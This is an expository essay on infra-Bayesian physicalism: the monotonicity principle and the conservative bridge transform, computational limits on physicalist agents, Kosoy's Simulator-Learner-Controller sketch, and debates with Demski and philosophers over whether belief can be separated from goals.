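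Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent could have a hypothesis that limits what is inside quarks. The original physicalism has no such hypotheses, because Kosoy and Appel wanted beliefs about programs to stay consistent when the agent adopts a more detailed theory of physics.

### Four responses from Kosoy and Appel

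Kosoy and Appel preferred to answer that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took centuries to stop thinking of minds as metaphysically special. If so, we may need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist world, perhaps with an extra rule that predicts which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This response might explain where human preferences come from, but it does not justify the principle, because someone can believe that only computations matter and still think some of them are bad. An AI that serves humans would also need to represent their preferences, whether or not those preferences are perfectly physicalist.

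They also considered that no agent can be certain that death is final, because it can't learn from experience what follows its own death, and a reasonable prior gives some weight to an afterlife. The patient who prefers to die might then have an unusual belief instead of a forbidden preference. This is implausible because the belief would have to be fairly strong. If the pain has a loss of 0.9 and death without an afterlife has a loss of 1, the patient will prefer death only if they give an afterlife a probability above 10%, even if that afterlife is perfect. Many people who firmly expect nothing after death would make the same choice. The response also doesn't explain why anyone would object to creating a new person who will only suffer.

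The boldest option was to accept the principle and its consequences. Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would probably still do nearly what the user wants. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. In an exception they mention, an AI that serves several users gives each a separate world, and one user's world contains atrocities against a copy of another user.

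The button is a more ordinary exception, because the suffering is a by-product of something slightly useful. An AI might, for example, predict how people would react to a disaster by simulating them in such detail that the simulated people suffer. AI safety researchers call this "mindcrime". A monotonic agent has some reason to avoid it, since the agent could use the computing power to run something it values instead. But it has no reason to prefer a method that uses the same amount of computing power and causes no suffering.

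The remaining possibility was that something was wrong with the formalism. Kosoy and Appel already knew of a simple fix, keeping only the "maximal" points of the bridge transform, where as few programs run as possible. They warned that this would spoil the transform's compatibility with refinement, and expected that loss to damage the agent's ability to learn. The later repair develops the same idea.

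### A weaker condition on hypotheses

Kosoy first relaxed the definition of a hypothesis. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Ogren develops Kosoy's proposal and credits her with all the mathematics.

A hypothesis here can omit the physical states, so it is a belief about pairs (y, α). In the original theory, treating α as the physical state and applying the bridge transform again had to give back exactly the same belief. The belief therefore had to include every case in which additional programs run. Kosoy requires only that the transform allow everything in the belief, so the belief can leave out some of what the transform allows.

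Ogren calls a belief of this kind a computationalist hypothesis and defines it equivalently as an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions. These conditions closely follow those of the bridge transform.

1. As before, y must belong to α.
2. If one replaces y with s(y) in any contribution in Θ, for any function s, and deletes the pairs in which s(y) is not in α, the result must also belong to Θ.

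For a single program that outputs 0 or 1, α = {0, 1} again means that the program does not run. Each hypothesis in the table contains all contributions on the listed pairs.

| Hypothesis | Possible pairs (output, α) | Original theory | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs | (0, {0}), (1, {1}) | allowed | allowed |
| It may or may not run | all four pairs | allowed | allowed |
| It does not run | (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}) | not allowed | allowed |
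| It does not run, and it outputs 0 | (0, {0, 1}) | not allowed | not allowed |

The monotonicity principle excluded the third row. The last row fails condition 2 because changing the output to 1 gives a pair that the hypothesis doesn't contain. A hypothesis therefore can't specify a program's output with certainty unless the program runs.

The definition also gives sensible results when several programs are involved. Suppose a machine runs program Q if and only if program P outputs 0, and P has only two possible outputs. Then P must run too. Otherwise α would contain universes with both outputs of P, and condition 2 would let us switch P's output while leaving α unchanged. But α already determines whether Q runs, so after the switch, Q would no longer run exactly when P outputs 0. Similarly, if two programs are logically equivalent, either both run or neither does.

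Weighted mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist. Ogren counts properties like these as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

### The conservative bridge transform

An agent still needs a way to turn a theory of physics into a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren renames the original bridge transform the "liberal" bridge transform and defines a "conservative" one in four steps.

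1. Apply the liberal transform to the physicalist hypothesis.
2. Keep only its maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if neither its sets α nor its probabilities can grow without taking it outside the liberal transform.
3. Apply the replacement and deletion in condition 2 to the maximal contributions, for every function s, and add the results.
4. Take the smallest closed convex set that contains all of these, and add every smaller contribution.

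The second step removes the monotonicity principle, and the other steps make the result a valid hypothesis. In Kosoy's interpretation, the agent now assumes that a program does not run unless the agent's theory of physics contains a reason why it must run.

In the button example, suppose the physical world reveals the results of both simulations if the agent presses the button and nothing about them if it doesn't. If the agent presses the button, α is so small that both programs certainly run. If it doesn't, the largest possible α contains every possible result of both simulations, so neither runs. Unlike the conservative transform, the liberal transform also allows any smaller α that contains the true universe.

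| Agent's choice | Worst-case loss, liberal transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| presses the button | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| leaves it alone | 1 | 0.01 |

The agent now leaves the button alone. It can also avoid mindcrime by roughly estimating what a suffering person would do instead of running the full computation. A selfish agent no longer has to judge its life by its best-off copy, and it can prefer death to agony.

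Ogren proves that applying the conservative transform and then discarding the physical states always produces a computationalist hypothesis, and that every computationalist hypothesis arises this way. Like the original transform, the conservative transform is idempotent.

### The price of the repair

The new transform loses compatibility with refinement, as Kosoy and Appel warned. A footnote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample with two computational universes and one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about which universe is true, the conservative transform implies that the program distinguishing them does not run. If the agent then learns that the first universe is true, the transform implies that the program certainly runs. The second belief refines the first but leads to a possibility that the first excluded.

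The same failure occurs when the agent describes the world in more detail. In the earlier example of a computer with a broken screen and a working memory chip, an agent that describes only the screen is now certain that the program does not run, instead of leaving the question open. If it adds the chip to its description, it becomes certain that the program runs.

This is a serious problem, because infra-Bayesianism was supposed to let an agent rely on a hypothesis that is true but incomplete. If the program simulates a person in agony, a hypothesis that correctly describes only the screen guarantees a loss of 0, but the actual loss is 1.

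A prior over several hypotheses reduces the damage. Suppose the agent in the button example gives weight *h* to the hypothesis that the agony is running somewhere hidden, whatever the agent does. Leaving the button alone then has an average loss of 0.01 + 0.99*h*, and pressing it still has a loss of 0.99, so the agent leaves the button alone unless *h* is above about 99%. With the liberal transform, every hypothesis includes the hidden agony, so no choice of weights can help.

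The agent may never be able to improve on its initial weight for such a hypothesis. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still contains some truth, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. Any guarantee for the new agents would have to allow for this limit.

Nobody has yet proved such a guarantee. According to Ogren, the theory's biggest gap is that it has no definition of regret under which physicalist agents can learn, and so no regret bounds. It is therefore unknown whether losing refinement damages learning as Kosoy and Appel expected. The freedom to dislike computations could itself hinder learning, because an agent may avoid experiments it needs if they risk running the wrong program. Ogren suggests that the agent might have to ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer, which would restore some of the indifference the repair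 was meant to remove.

The definition of the bridge transform may also change. Ogren would like a list of properties that only one definition satisfies, but nobody has found such a list. The current proofs cover only finite sets of computational universes and physical states, though Ogren expects them to extend to infinite ones.

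## Limits on computation

A physicalist agent needs a trusted computer because it doesn't know in advance what most programs output. Limited computation causes two problems. An agent can't work out everything its hypotheses imply, so it has to be uncertain about mathematics as well as physics. It also has to learn and plan in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Appel's theory models the first problem, but most of its results don't account for the second.

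### An agent with a computer

Suppose a robot has to send a lorry over one of two bridges, and only one will hold. A program P calculates the stresses. The robot knows that the left bridge holds if P outputs 0 and the right one holds if P outputs 1. For an ordinary Bayesian, this hypothesis already assigns probability 1 to one of the bridges holding. To use the hypothesis, the Bayesian has to find out which bridge that is by running P, however long this takes. Otherwise it has to leave the hypothesis out of its prior.

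In 2019 Kosoy proposed "Turing reinforcement learning", in which the agent can run programs as actions and receives their outputs as observations. The agent treats each output as an unknown fact and decides which programs are worth running and when.

Let a safe arrival be worth 1 and a collapse 0, and let the delay from running P cost 0.1.

| Policy | Value if P outputs 0 | Value if P outputs 1 | Worst case |
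|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run P, then choose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The agent runs P and takes the bridge that will hold. An agent that gave each output a probability of 1/2 would also run P here, but it would guess if the penalty for the delay were more than 0.5. The maximin agent would accept any penalty below 1, unless it had a coin that Murphy couldn't predict. Complete Knightian uncertainty about a calculation can therefore make an agent accept too large a penalty to do it.

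The last row of the table assumes that the computer shows P's true output. Kosoy and Appel express this assumption as a relation C between destinies and computational universes, where *d*C*y* means that destiny *d* is possible in universe *y*. For example, the destiny "runs P, reads 0, goes left" is possible only in universes where P outputs 0. Without this relation, Murphy could make the computer show 0 when the true output is 1, so running P would guarantee nothing.

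### Learning mathematics between decisions

An agent with a computer can also prepare for decisions it doesn't face yet. Suppose it plays chess against an opponent who plays endgames perfectly. A short program P₁ finds the opponent's moves by searching every continuation, and a long program P₂ looks up the same moves in an enormous table. The agent can learn "the opponent plays like P₁" from relatively few games because the hypothesis is short, but P₁ is too slow to use during a game. P₂ is fast enough, but the agent would have to see a vast number of positions to learn the whole table.

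Between games, however, the agent can run both programs on many positions and learn that they agree. It then needs to watch only enough games to learn the short hypothesis before it can use the table.

Kosoy would like to turn this story into a theorem about any physical hypothesis H combined with any mathematical hypothesis M. The number of observations the agent needs should depend on the complexity of H, and the number of program runs on the complexity of M. For example, if the agent needed one observation per bit, and the physical hypothesis about chess were a thousand bits long and the mathematical one a billion, it would need to see a thousand of the opponent's moves instead of a billion. Kosoy called the idea "rather half-baked" when she proposed it and had not worked out the details.

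### Programs that simulate the agent

The bridge program has nothing to do with the agent's own code. Kosoy and Appel need a condition of this kind to extend their translation of Cartesian problems into physicalist form to agents with a computer. Let *z* stand for the outputs of all programs that don't involve the agent. A "Turing environment" first draws *z* from a distribution μ that is the same for every policy, and then behaves like an ordinary environment that may depend on *z*. Under policy π, the probability of *z* together with destiny *d* is

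μ(z) × φ(d | z, π).

A "Turing law" comes from a set of Turing environments, just as a causal law comes from a set of ordinary environments. For the two bridges, the set contains one environment for each probability from 0 to 1 that P outputs 0.

Kosoy and Appel call the independence of *z* from the policy a "no entanglement" assumption. If this assumption holds and the computer's readings always match *z*, a selfish physicalist agent assigns each policy the same expected loss as a Cartesian agent would. The bridge transform may not determine which other programs the universe runs, but this doesn't affect a selfish agent's loss, which depends only on runs of its own program.

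The assumption fails if the agent can simulate itself. The output of a program that calculates which bridge the agent would choose depends on the agent's policy, so no fixed μ describes it. A selfish agent could also run its own code through every step of an invented life in which all goes well. The physical world would then determine what the code does at each step, so this life would count as one the agent experiences. Under Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss function, only the best-off copy matters, so the agent's loss can't be higher than that of the invented life, whatever happens to the robot. A Cartesian agent would not count the simulated life as its own experience.

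### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a different treatment of mathematical uncertainty, in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes. The probabilities work like market prices, and no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

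Kosoy doubts that this is the right standard, because an agent loses nothing to traders it can't trade with. She would rather derive rules for belief from their effect on the agent's reward. Demski, who favours logical induction, argues that a person can sensibly change their mind after sleeping on a question, without new evidence. Kosoy answers that an agent with a computer does have new evidence, from the programs it has run. Someone who saw only its beliefs about the physical world would see them change for no apparent reason.

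Goals without a deadline are harder for Kosoy's approach. If an agent wants someone to press a button eventually, no finite calculation or observation can show that nobody ever will. Logical induction still assigns a probability to that claim, whereas a Turing reinforcement learning agent learns only from programs it has run for a finite time. Kosoy is sceptical of such goals. Demski suspects that a broader theory could include both approaches, perhaps by using a market with a gap between buying and selling prices, like the gap between lower and upper expectations.

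### The Simulator, the Learner and the Controller

Kosoy has also sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents, which could fill the gap that Ogren describes. The definition divides the agent into three modules.

- The Simulator is a universal computer that runs whatever programs the Learner requests and reports the results. These can be "thought experiments", such as rough simulations of a plan.
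- The Learner chooses the experiments and uses the results to write a program for the Controller.
- The Controller is a computer connected to the outside world. It runs the Learner's program, which receives observations and chooses actions.

The Learner works only in a training phase, where it writes a program without observations from outside. The Controller then runs that program in a deployment phase. In the bridge example, the Learner would simulate many crossings under the agent's prior about physics and then write a program for choosing a bridge.

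The separation matters because of traps. A robot that tests a real bridge may destroy the lorry, but the Simulator can repeat a simulated collapse without destroying anything. Kosoy therefore gives up on a general guarantee that the agent learns the true physics, and requires only that it learn the mathematics it needs to plan well under its prior about physics. Suppose the agent's first move leads to Heaven or Hell, and its prior gives a 90% probability that the left move leads to Heaven. A fully trained agent goes left. If Hell is on the left, the agent suffers the worst possible outcome even though it has learned everything the definition requires.

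Mathematics is learnable in this sense only if the agent ignores the side effects of its computations, such as mindcrime or an overheated building. Kosoy compares this condition to Yudkowsky's principle that a fair decision problem depends on what an agent decides, not on how it decides. But the side effects still occur, and the definition gives the Learner no reason to reduce them.

The Learner also needs to make random choices. Suppose it estimates how often a plan fails by simulating it in a sample of cases. If it chose the cases by a fixed rule, Murphy could make the plan work in exactly those cases and fail in all the others. With a random sample, the Learner is only occasionally misled. Yet if the universe contains enough copies of the agent, some copy will almost certainly draw a misleading sample, and a worst-case calculation could give that copy too much importance. Kosoy therefore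 scores a random policy μ by

min over π of { loss(π) + d(π, μ) },

where *d* is the total variation distance between the policies. If μ differs from a policy with a loss of 0.2 only in a mistake it makes with probability 0.001, its score is at most 0.201.

Much of this is still conjecture. Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any program, and that every program that halts does so quickly enough once training is sufficiently long. She doesn't require the agent to learn about programs that never halt. The sketch specifies what a Learner should achieve but doesn't include an algorithm for it.

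Kosoy also expects such agents to handle a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of π. If the mugger uses the same digit repeatedly during training, the agent learns the digit and stops paying when it has nothing to gain. If he uses a new digit each time, it keeps paying. She has left the exact conditions for this behaviour to later work. She also argues, informally, that the training phase is safe because a program that never sees the outside world is unlikely to learn how to attack it.

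### What the theory assumes the agent can calculate

All of these proposals limit what the agent knows about programs, but they mostly leave out the computation needed to decide what to do with that knowledge. The table lists the limits that each part of the theory models and the calculations that it assumes are feasible or require no resources.

| Part of the theory | Limit it models | Calculation it takes for granted |
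|---|---|---|
| Credal sets as hypotheses | The agent can't simulate the whole world | Finding the policy with the best worst case |
| Turing reinforcement learning | The agent doesn't know a program's output until it runs it | Deciding which programs to run |
| Simulator, Learner and Controller | Training time is finite | Any halting program, given enough training |
| √T regret bounds | Observations are limited | All calculations between observations |
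| Bridge transform | The agent is uncertain about program outputs | The transform itself |

Bayesian agents have similar difficulties. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that AIXI becomes computable if the programs in its prior have limited resources, but the resulting agents typically still need an infeasible amount of computation. Efficient algorithms exist for some narrower priors, such as those over Markov decision processes with few states, if every action is reversible. Once there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, including when there are only a few deterministic hypotheses. An efficient method would therefore also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Infra-Bayesian planning includes Bayesian planning as a special case, so it can't be easier in general.

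Credal sets can reduce the computation an agent needs, because a hypothesis can be easy to plan with even if the world is not. The agent that relies on "every odd-numbered bit is 0" does almost no calculation. If an agent has a short list of such hypotheses and the world starts afresh in each episode, it can find the maximin policy for each hypothesis, treat these policies as the arms of an adversarial bandit, and run a standard bandit algorithm. Low regret against the best arm in hindsight then guarantees low infra-Bayesian regret.

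This method is practical for a hundred hypotheses, but there are about a trillion 40-bit descriptions. An agent that used all of them as hypotheses would need about a trillion episodes just to try each arm once.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm needs far fewer episodes because it can learn about many hypotheses from one observation, but it requires a very large calculation because it chooses probabilities for whole policies. With ten states, two actions and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) deterministic policies, even if the agent's action depends only on the current state and step. An efficient algorithm with the same √T rate, if one exists, would have to avoid listing them.

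### The cost of the bridge transform

If we apply the definition of the bridge transform directly, the calculation grows even faster. With three programs that output 0 or 1, there are 8 computational universes and 1,024 pairs (*y*, α) in which *y* belongs to α. The second condition refers to all 8⁸ (about 17 million) functions from universes to universes. With ten programs, there are 1,024 universes, 2¹⁰³³ pairs and 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ functions.

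Listing every case is hopeless with numbers this large, but a clever method might need to check very few cases. For a causal law, Kosoy and Appel prove a formula that gives the transform without a search, in which the largest α for each destiny is the set of all policies compatible with it. They have not determined how hard the calculation is in general, and they note that a comparison of physicalist agents with resource-limited versions of AIXI might depend on that difficulty.

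The definition also covers only finitely many programs, whereas AIXI considers infinitely many. Kosoy has proposed a mathematical structure for extending the definition, based on functions in which each output depends on finitely many inputs and each input affects finitely many outputs.

### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

AIXI is defined by its policy, which is optimal for its prior, and this definition works even though no program can carry out the policy. But a physicalist agent's losses depend on its source code, because the code determines which computations count as its own. An optimal program would have to follow the policy that is best for an agent with its own code. If a designer finds the best policy for one program and writes a second program to carry it out, a different policy may be best for the second program because its code is different.

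One could drop the requirement that a single finite program describe the agent, but Kosoy and Appel see no obvious reason why an agent that matches its own optimal policy should then exist. The brute-force search they suggest for achieving high physicalist intelligence avoids the problem by looking only for a nearly optimal policy, but it would take far too long to run. A program that refers to its own code can also be written in several ways, and Kosoy notes that these can lead to different decisions.

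A selfish physicalist agent is equivalent to a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior that refers to the agent's source code. AIXI has no source code, so it may not do as well as the physicalist agent, even though its prior gives some weight to every computable prior. A computable Cartesian agent does have source code, but its intelligence relative to AIXI's prior can't exceed the length in bits of its shortest description, so a highly intelligent one needs a long description. If that description takes a million bits, physicalism starts with a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the agent would need a lot of data to learn physicalism.

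### The search for a compact language

A practical agent would need hypotheses that are rich enough to describe the real world and feasible to plan with, and a prior that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the priors with known efficient algorithms aren't rich enough and usually don't favour simplicity. One of its ideas is a "frugal compositional language", which would build complex hypotheses out of simple parts while keeping the amount of computation small.

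Infra-Bayesian logic is a candidate for such a language. Each of its formulas would stand for an infra-Bayesian belief, whereas a formula in ordinary logic stands for the set of cases in which it is true. An agent could then join short statements with "and" or "or" to form a detailed hypothesis. The logic needs a semantics, a rule that determines which belief each formula stands for, but attempts to find a satisfactory one have so far failed.

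One difficulty is that a tiny error in a number the agent has estimated from data can turn a usable hypothesis of the form "A and B" into a contradiction. The natural meaning of "A and B" is the set of distributions that belong to both A and B. Suppose A contains the distributions that give rain a chance of at most 0.5, and B contains those that give it a chance of at least *x*. Exactly one distribution belongs to both if *x* is 0.5, but none does if *x* is 0.5001.

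## Whether belief can be separated from goals

Philosophers distinguish epistemic rationality (believing well) from instrumental rationality (choosing well given one's goals). Bayesian theory keeps the two separate. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% can give this number to a farmer who wants rain and to a couple planning an outdoor wedding, and each can combine it with their own goals. Infra-Bayesianism only partly separates beliefs from goals.

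Kosoy made the strongest claim in a discussion with Demski, where she wrote that epistemic rationality is "subservient to instrumental rationality", so we should derive standards for belief from standards for action. She offered this as an opinion, not a result. Three narrower claims come from the mathematics: updated beliefs depend on rewards the agent can no longer get, physicalist agents plan mainly by theories under which their choices matter, and for a physicalist agent, learning something can itself do harm.

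### Beliefs that depend on lost rewards

The infra-Bayesian update counts rewards from histories that the evidence has ruled out. Two agents can therefore start with the same credal set for Ellsberg's urn, hear the same announcement and still bet on different colours. A forecaster could not give both the same updated belief. The implementation by Aryal and colleagues also needs the agent's reward function for every update.

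Any update rule that keeps a maximin agent to its plans must take the payment for yellow into account, not just Kosoy and Appel's formula. Before the announcement, a maximin agent prefers red if yellow pays nothing and black if yellow pays the full prize. To keep to its plans, it must have the same preferences after the announcement. The remaining bets are identical in the two games, so no updated belief that ignores the payment for yellow can produce both preferences. A Bayesian avoids the problem because the payment for yellow adds the same amount to the value of both bets.

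Kosoy has pointed out that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. They treated a belief as a ranking of actions, which makes the connection between beliefs and preferences explicit.

*Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) proposes a rule under which the updated value of a bet depends only on what it pays in the cases that are still possible. The agent's preferences don't change over time. The tradeoff is that the agent may care about when its uncertainty is resolved, even if the final payoffs are the same.

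### Four ways to keep them apart

The most natural objection is that the initial credal set involves no goals. For example, "The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others" describes only the urn. An agent can store this set with a record of everything it has observed, and a forecaster could send both to any number of people, who would update for themselves. Goals are needed only when the agent compresses the set and the record into a single updated state.

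This objection is largely right, and it limits what the proof shows. The agent's information remains independent of its goals. But a Bayesian can throw away the record and use the updated probabilities for any later goal, while an infra-Bayesian who does the same is left with a state that can be used for only one reward function.

Some initial hypotheses also do more than describe the world. The Nirvana construction, for example, includes a reward that no real situation contains. One reader of the original sequence remarked that a "belief" of this kind is partly a claim about which parts of reality the agent cares about. The construction still works for any reward function, so it doesn't tie the hypothesis to one goal, whereas Kosoy's way of reproducing minimax regret requires the hypothesis to change whenever the reward function does.

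An agent can also choose a complete policy at the start and never update. Its only belief is then the initial set, so the goal-dependent state never arises. But after the announcement, the agent has no updated belief about the urn that others could consult. Its policy specifies which bet to place, and someone with other goals would learn little from that.

Another way to separate belief from goals is to use Epstein and Schneider's rectangular credal sets, which let the agent ignore rewards it would have received had events gone differently. This works for a single hypothesis but can fail for an agent with a prior over several. Suppose a machine may or may not start, and if it does, the agent presses X or Y. The correct button wins 1 point. Under hypothesis A, the machine starts with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and X is correct. Under hypothesis B, it starts with probability 0.5, and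 Y is correct. Both hypotheses are rectangular, and the agent gives them equal weight. The machine then starts.

| Payment if the machine had not started | Still at stake under A | Still at stake under B | Updated weight of A | Agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% | Y |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% | X |

The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by how much is still at stake under it. If the machine pays nothing when it doesn't start, an agent that will press X can count on only 0.2 under A. If it pays 1, an agent that will press X is certain of 1 under A and an agent that will press Y can count on only 0.2, so 0.8 is at stake. The payment for not starting therefore changes which hypothesis the agent favours, even though it would not matter to an agent that held either hypothesis alone. Infra-Bayesian agents are supposed to learn which of many hypotheses they can rely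 on, so rectangular hypotheses don't generally restore the separation between belief and goals.

A different objection is that Bayesian choice mixes belief and value too. Someone who gives a flood a probability of 0.1 and values protection against it at 10 will pay as much for a flood barrier as someone who gives it 0.5 and values protection at 2, so we can't tell from the purchase who believes what. But values play no part in Bayesian updating. If a new report is twice as likely to appear before a flood as otherwise, both people double their odds of a flood.

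### Theories under which choices matter

A physicalist agent chooses its policy in advance, so a theory of physics affects its choice only to the extent that the policy makes a difference under that theory. Kosoy and Appel present *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* as a "formal decision theory" that realizes naturalized induction, although induction is usually considered a matter of belief.

How well a theory fits the evidence can differ greatly from how much it affects the agent's decisions. Suppose a selfish agent sees a red light. According to one theory, the universe contains a single copy of the agent, which had a 1% chance of seeing red. According to a second theory, there are so many copies that every possible observation occurs. If we measure fit by the probability that some copy sees red, the second theory fits 100 times better. But under that theory the agent's policy makes no difference,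 because some copy always has the best possible life. The agent therefore decides how to respond to red as if the first theory were true.

It would be misleading to say that the agent *believes* the first theory. A Bayesian deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow also ignores the possibility that the world will end tonight, because the umbrella would then make no difference. She can still say how probable she thinks that is. A physicalist agent could similarly use the prior and the bridge transform, without a loss function, to calculate a separate score for how well each theory predicts the agent's observations. The probability of at least one red light may not be the right score, since it rewards theories for containing many observers. But the difficulty of choosing a score doesn't show that every possible score depends on goals.

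### When finding out does harm

When a physicalist agent works out a program's output and remembers it, the agent causes the universe to run that program. If the agent's loss depends on whether that program runs, acquiring the belief itself raises or lowers the loss.

Suppose an agent loses 0.4 if it makes the wrong decision. A detailed simulation of a person would always identify the right decision, while a rough estimate would identify it 90% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the simulated person would suffer, and the agent assigns that suffering a loss of 0.05, it does better to use the estimate and remain less certain.

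All thinking uses resources such as electricity, but the amount depends on the method, and a more efficient computer would use less electricity. By contrast, any method that makes the agent certain of the program's output counts as running the program.

This version of the claim depends on how the designer sets up the agent. Under the monotonicity principle, finding something out can be good in itself but never bad, so the agent can count the simulation as a harm only with the conservative transform. Even then, a designer could restore the separation between belief and goals with a loss function that ignores every program the agent might want to run for information. Kosoy's definition of learning for physicalist agents ignores side effects in a similar way.

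The harm also affects only which questions the agent tries to answer. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber, 2013) discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who avoids finding out how a film ends before he watches it. His wish to be surprised gives him a reason to avoid reviews, but if he reads one by accident, the wish doesn't change what the review is evidence for. Similarly, an agent that declines to run a simulation has no reason to believe anything false about the result.

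### Kosoy and Demski on standards for belief

Kosoy also makes a broader claim about what makes any belief rational. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she says that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A regret bound then shows which facts an agent can learn and how fast, so nobody has to look inside the agent for beliefs.

Suppose two theories of the tides recommend the same sailing times. A sailor who always leaves at the right time behaves optimally under both, so by this definition she has learned whichever one is true, even if she has never heard of either. The definition is acceptable if we only want to guarantee that she arrives safely, but it is less plausible as an account of what she knows. Kosoy's own work on ambiguous online learning uses a stricter standard, which counts mistaken predictions whether or not they affect a reward.

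Demski defends the standard behind logical induction, which applies to beliefs directly. Anyone can criticise a pattern of belief by describing a trader who would exploit it, without knowing how the reasoner works. Demski accepts that Kosoy's objection about traders the agent never meets identifies a weakness, and says he would welcome a formal connection to practical success. He still gives the approach a lot of credit because arguments about exploitation have led to so many properties of belief that seem attractive for other reasons.

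Kosoy defends expected utility in much the same way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a coherence theorem, which derives expected utility from a few natural assumptions, as "a piece of evidence, not a completely watertight proof". She puts more weight on the large body of successful theory that expected utility supports. So neither thinks a betting argument or a list of axioms settles what rationality is, and both judge a standard partly by how fruitful it is. They disagree about whether a standard for belief needs a practical justification before we accept it.

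For example, Demski thinks a good theory should represent an agent as respecting logic, such as by giving probability 1 to statements that it can easily prove. Kosoy asked for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it didn't respect logic. Demski answered that he didn't think he could produce one and wasn't claiming that such an agent was defective. He argued that logical reasoning is an important part of rationality, so a theory that leaves it out explains less, even if its agents choose well.

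Some work derives a standard for belief from rewards, as Kosoy recommends. Under a 2023 theory of bounded rationality, an agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. Agents that meet this requirement come to value both random and "pseudo-random" lotteries at their expected reward. The results of a pseudo-random lottery are fixed but too hard for the agents to calculate. An agent with sensible probabilities would behave the same way, although the requirement is stated only in terms of rewards.

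Kosoy's approach has more trouble with goals that the agent can't observe. If an agent never receives information about its reward, its success can't guide its beliefs, so they can be judged only by its predictions. Kosoy replied that she had already formalised agents that can get information about their reward, though they sometimes have to give something up to get it. She doubted that completely unobservable goals were interesting. That may be a sensible limit for a theory of learning, but it needs more support as a claim about rationality in general, because we can ask whether a belief is reasonable even if nothing the believer wants depends on it.

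Demski also questions whether goals are stable enough to be the foundation. People change what they want by thinking about it, and he considers some of these changes legitimate. He pictures a person's values as prices in a market that keep moving as the person deliberates. If so, someone who derives standards for belief from goals has to say which goals, and that may depend on beliefs the person hasn't formed yet. Kosoy finds it fairly easy to imagine that she has a fixed utility function, apart from some inconsistency in how she discounts the future. She also gives arguments about human values less weight than arguments about rational agents in general.

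### Is believing well a way of choosing well?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute without reference to infra-Bayesianism. Skipper's *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality* begins with an argument against reducing rational belief to rational action. In its example, Charlie has eaten soap many times and hated it, but he remains certain that the next bar will taste great, so he eats it. He acts in line with his beliefs, but in a sense he acts irrationally, because he has ignored his evidence. Rational action therefore depends on rational belief. Now suppose we define rational beliefs as those with the highest expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and if these must be the rational ones, the definition is circular.

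Kosoy's standard avoids this circle because a regret bound requires the agent to do well whichever hypothesis in a class is true, rather than on average over someone's beliefs. But someone has to choose the class, and rewards alone don't determine that choice. For example, a bound that covers only worlds in which soap tastes great would not count against Charlie.

Skipper's own solution starts from "evidential probability", the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. It doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and Skipper assumes that we can define it without mentioning what anyone ought to believe. The rational beliefs are those with the highest expected utility according to the evidential probabilities, and the rational actions are those with the highest expected utility according to the rational beliefs. Goals therefore influence which beliefs are rational, but neither kind of rationality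 reduces to the other. The weak point is the assumption about how evidential probability can be defined, which Skipper acknowledges some philosophers doubt.

Skipper also points out that in a Dutch-book argument, we can use a premise about action to discover something about belief even if rational belief is more basic than rational action. We can similarly use a thermometer to detect a fever it didn't cause. So if regret bounds turn out to identify good beliefs, this won't show that the beliefs are good *because* of the reward they bring.

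Kelly rejects the instrumental view because a person's goals don't seem to affect what they have reason to believe. Adam Leite replied on the instrumentalists' behalf that strong evidence alone doesn't give anyone a reason to form a belief, since many truths are not worth thinking about. Kelly answered that it sounds paradoxical to say "I have overwhelming evidence for this, but no reason to think it is true".

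Brössel and colleagues take a position between the two. They hold that epistemic rationality is instrumental, but relative to the goal of believing the truth, whether or not the person has that goal. Similarly, there is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if it has a positive expected gain, even for someone who doesn't care about money. Kelly's sentence sounds paradoxical because we assume by default that people want to believe the truth. Their claim is much weaker than Kosoy's, since the goal that defines rational belief is the same for everyone.

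The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a mathematical version of this idea. A true belief earns R points, a false one loses W, and the ordinary rules of decision theory apply. Someone who believes both a statement and its negation is right once and wrong once, so she scores R − W in every possible world. If W is larger than R, that score is negative, and she would do better to believe neither, which scores zero.

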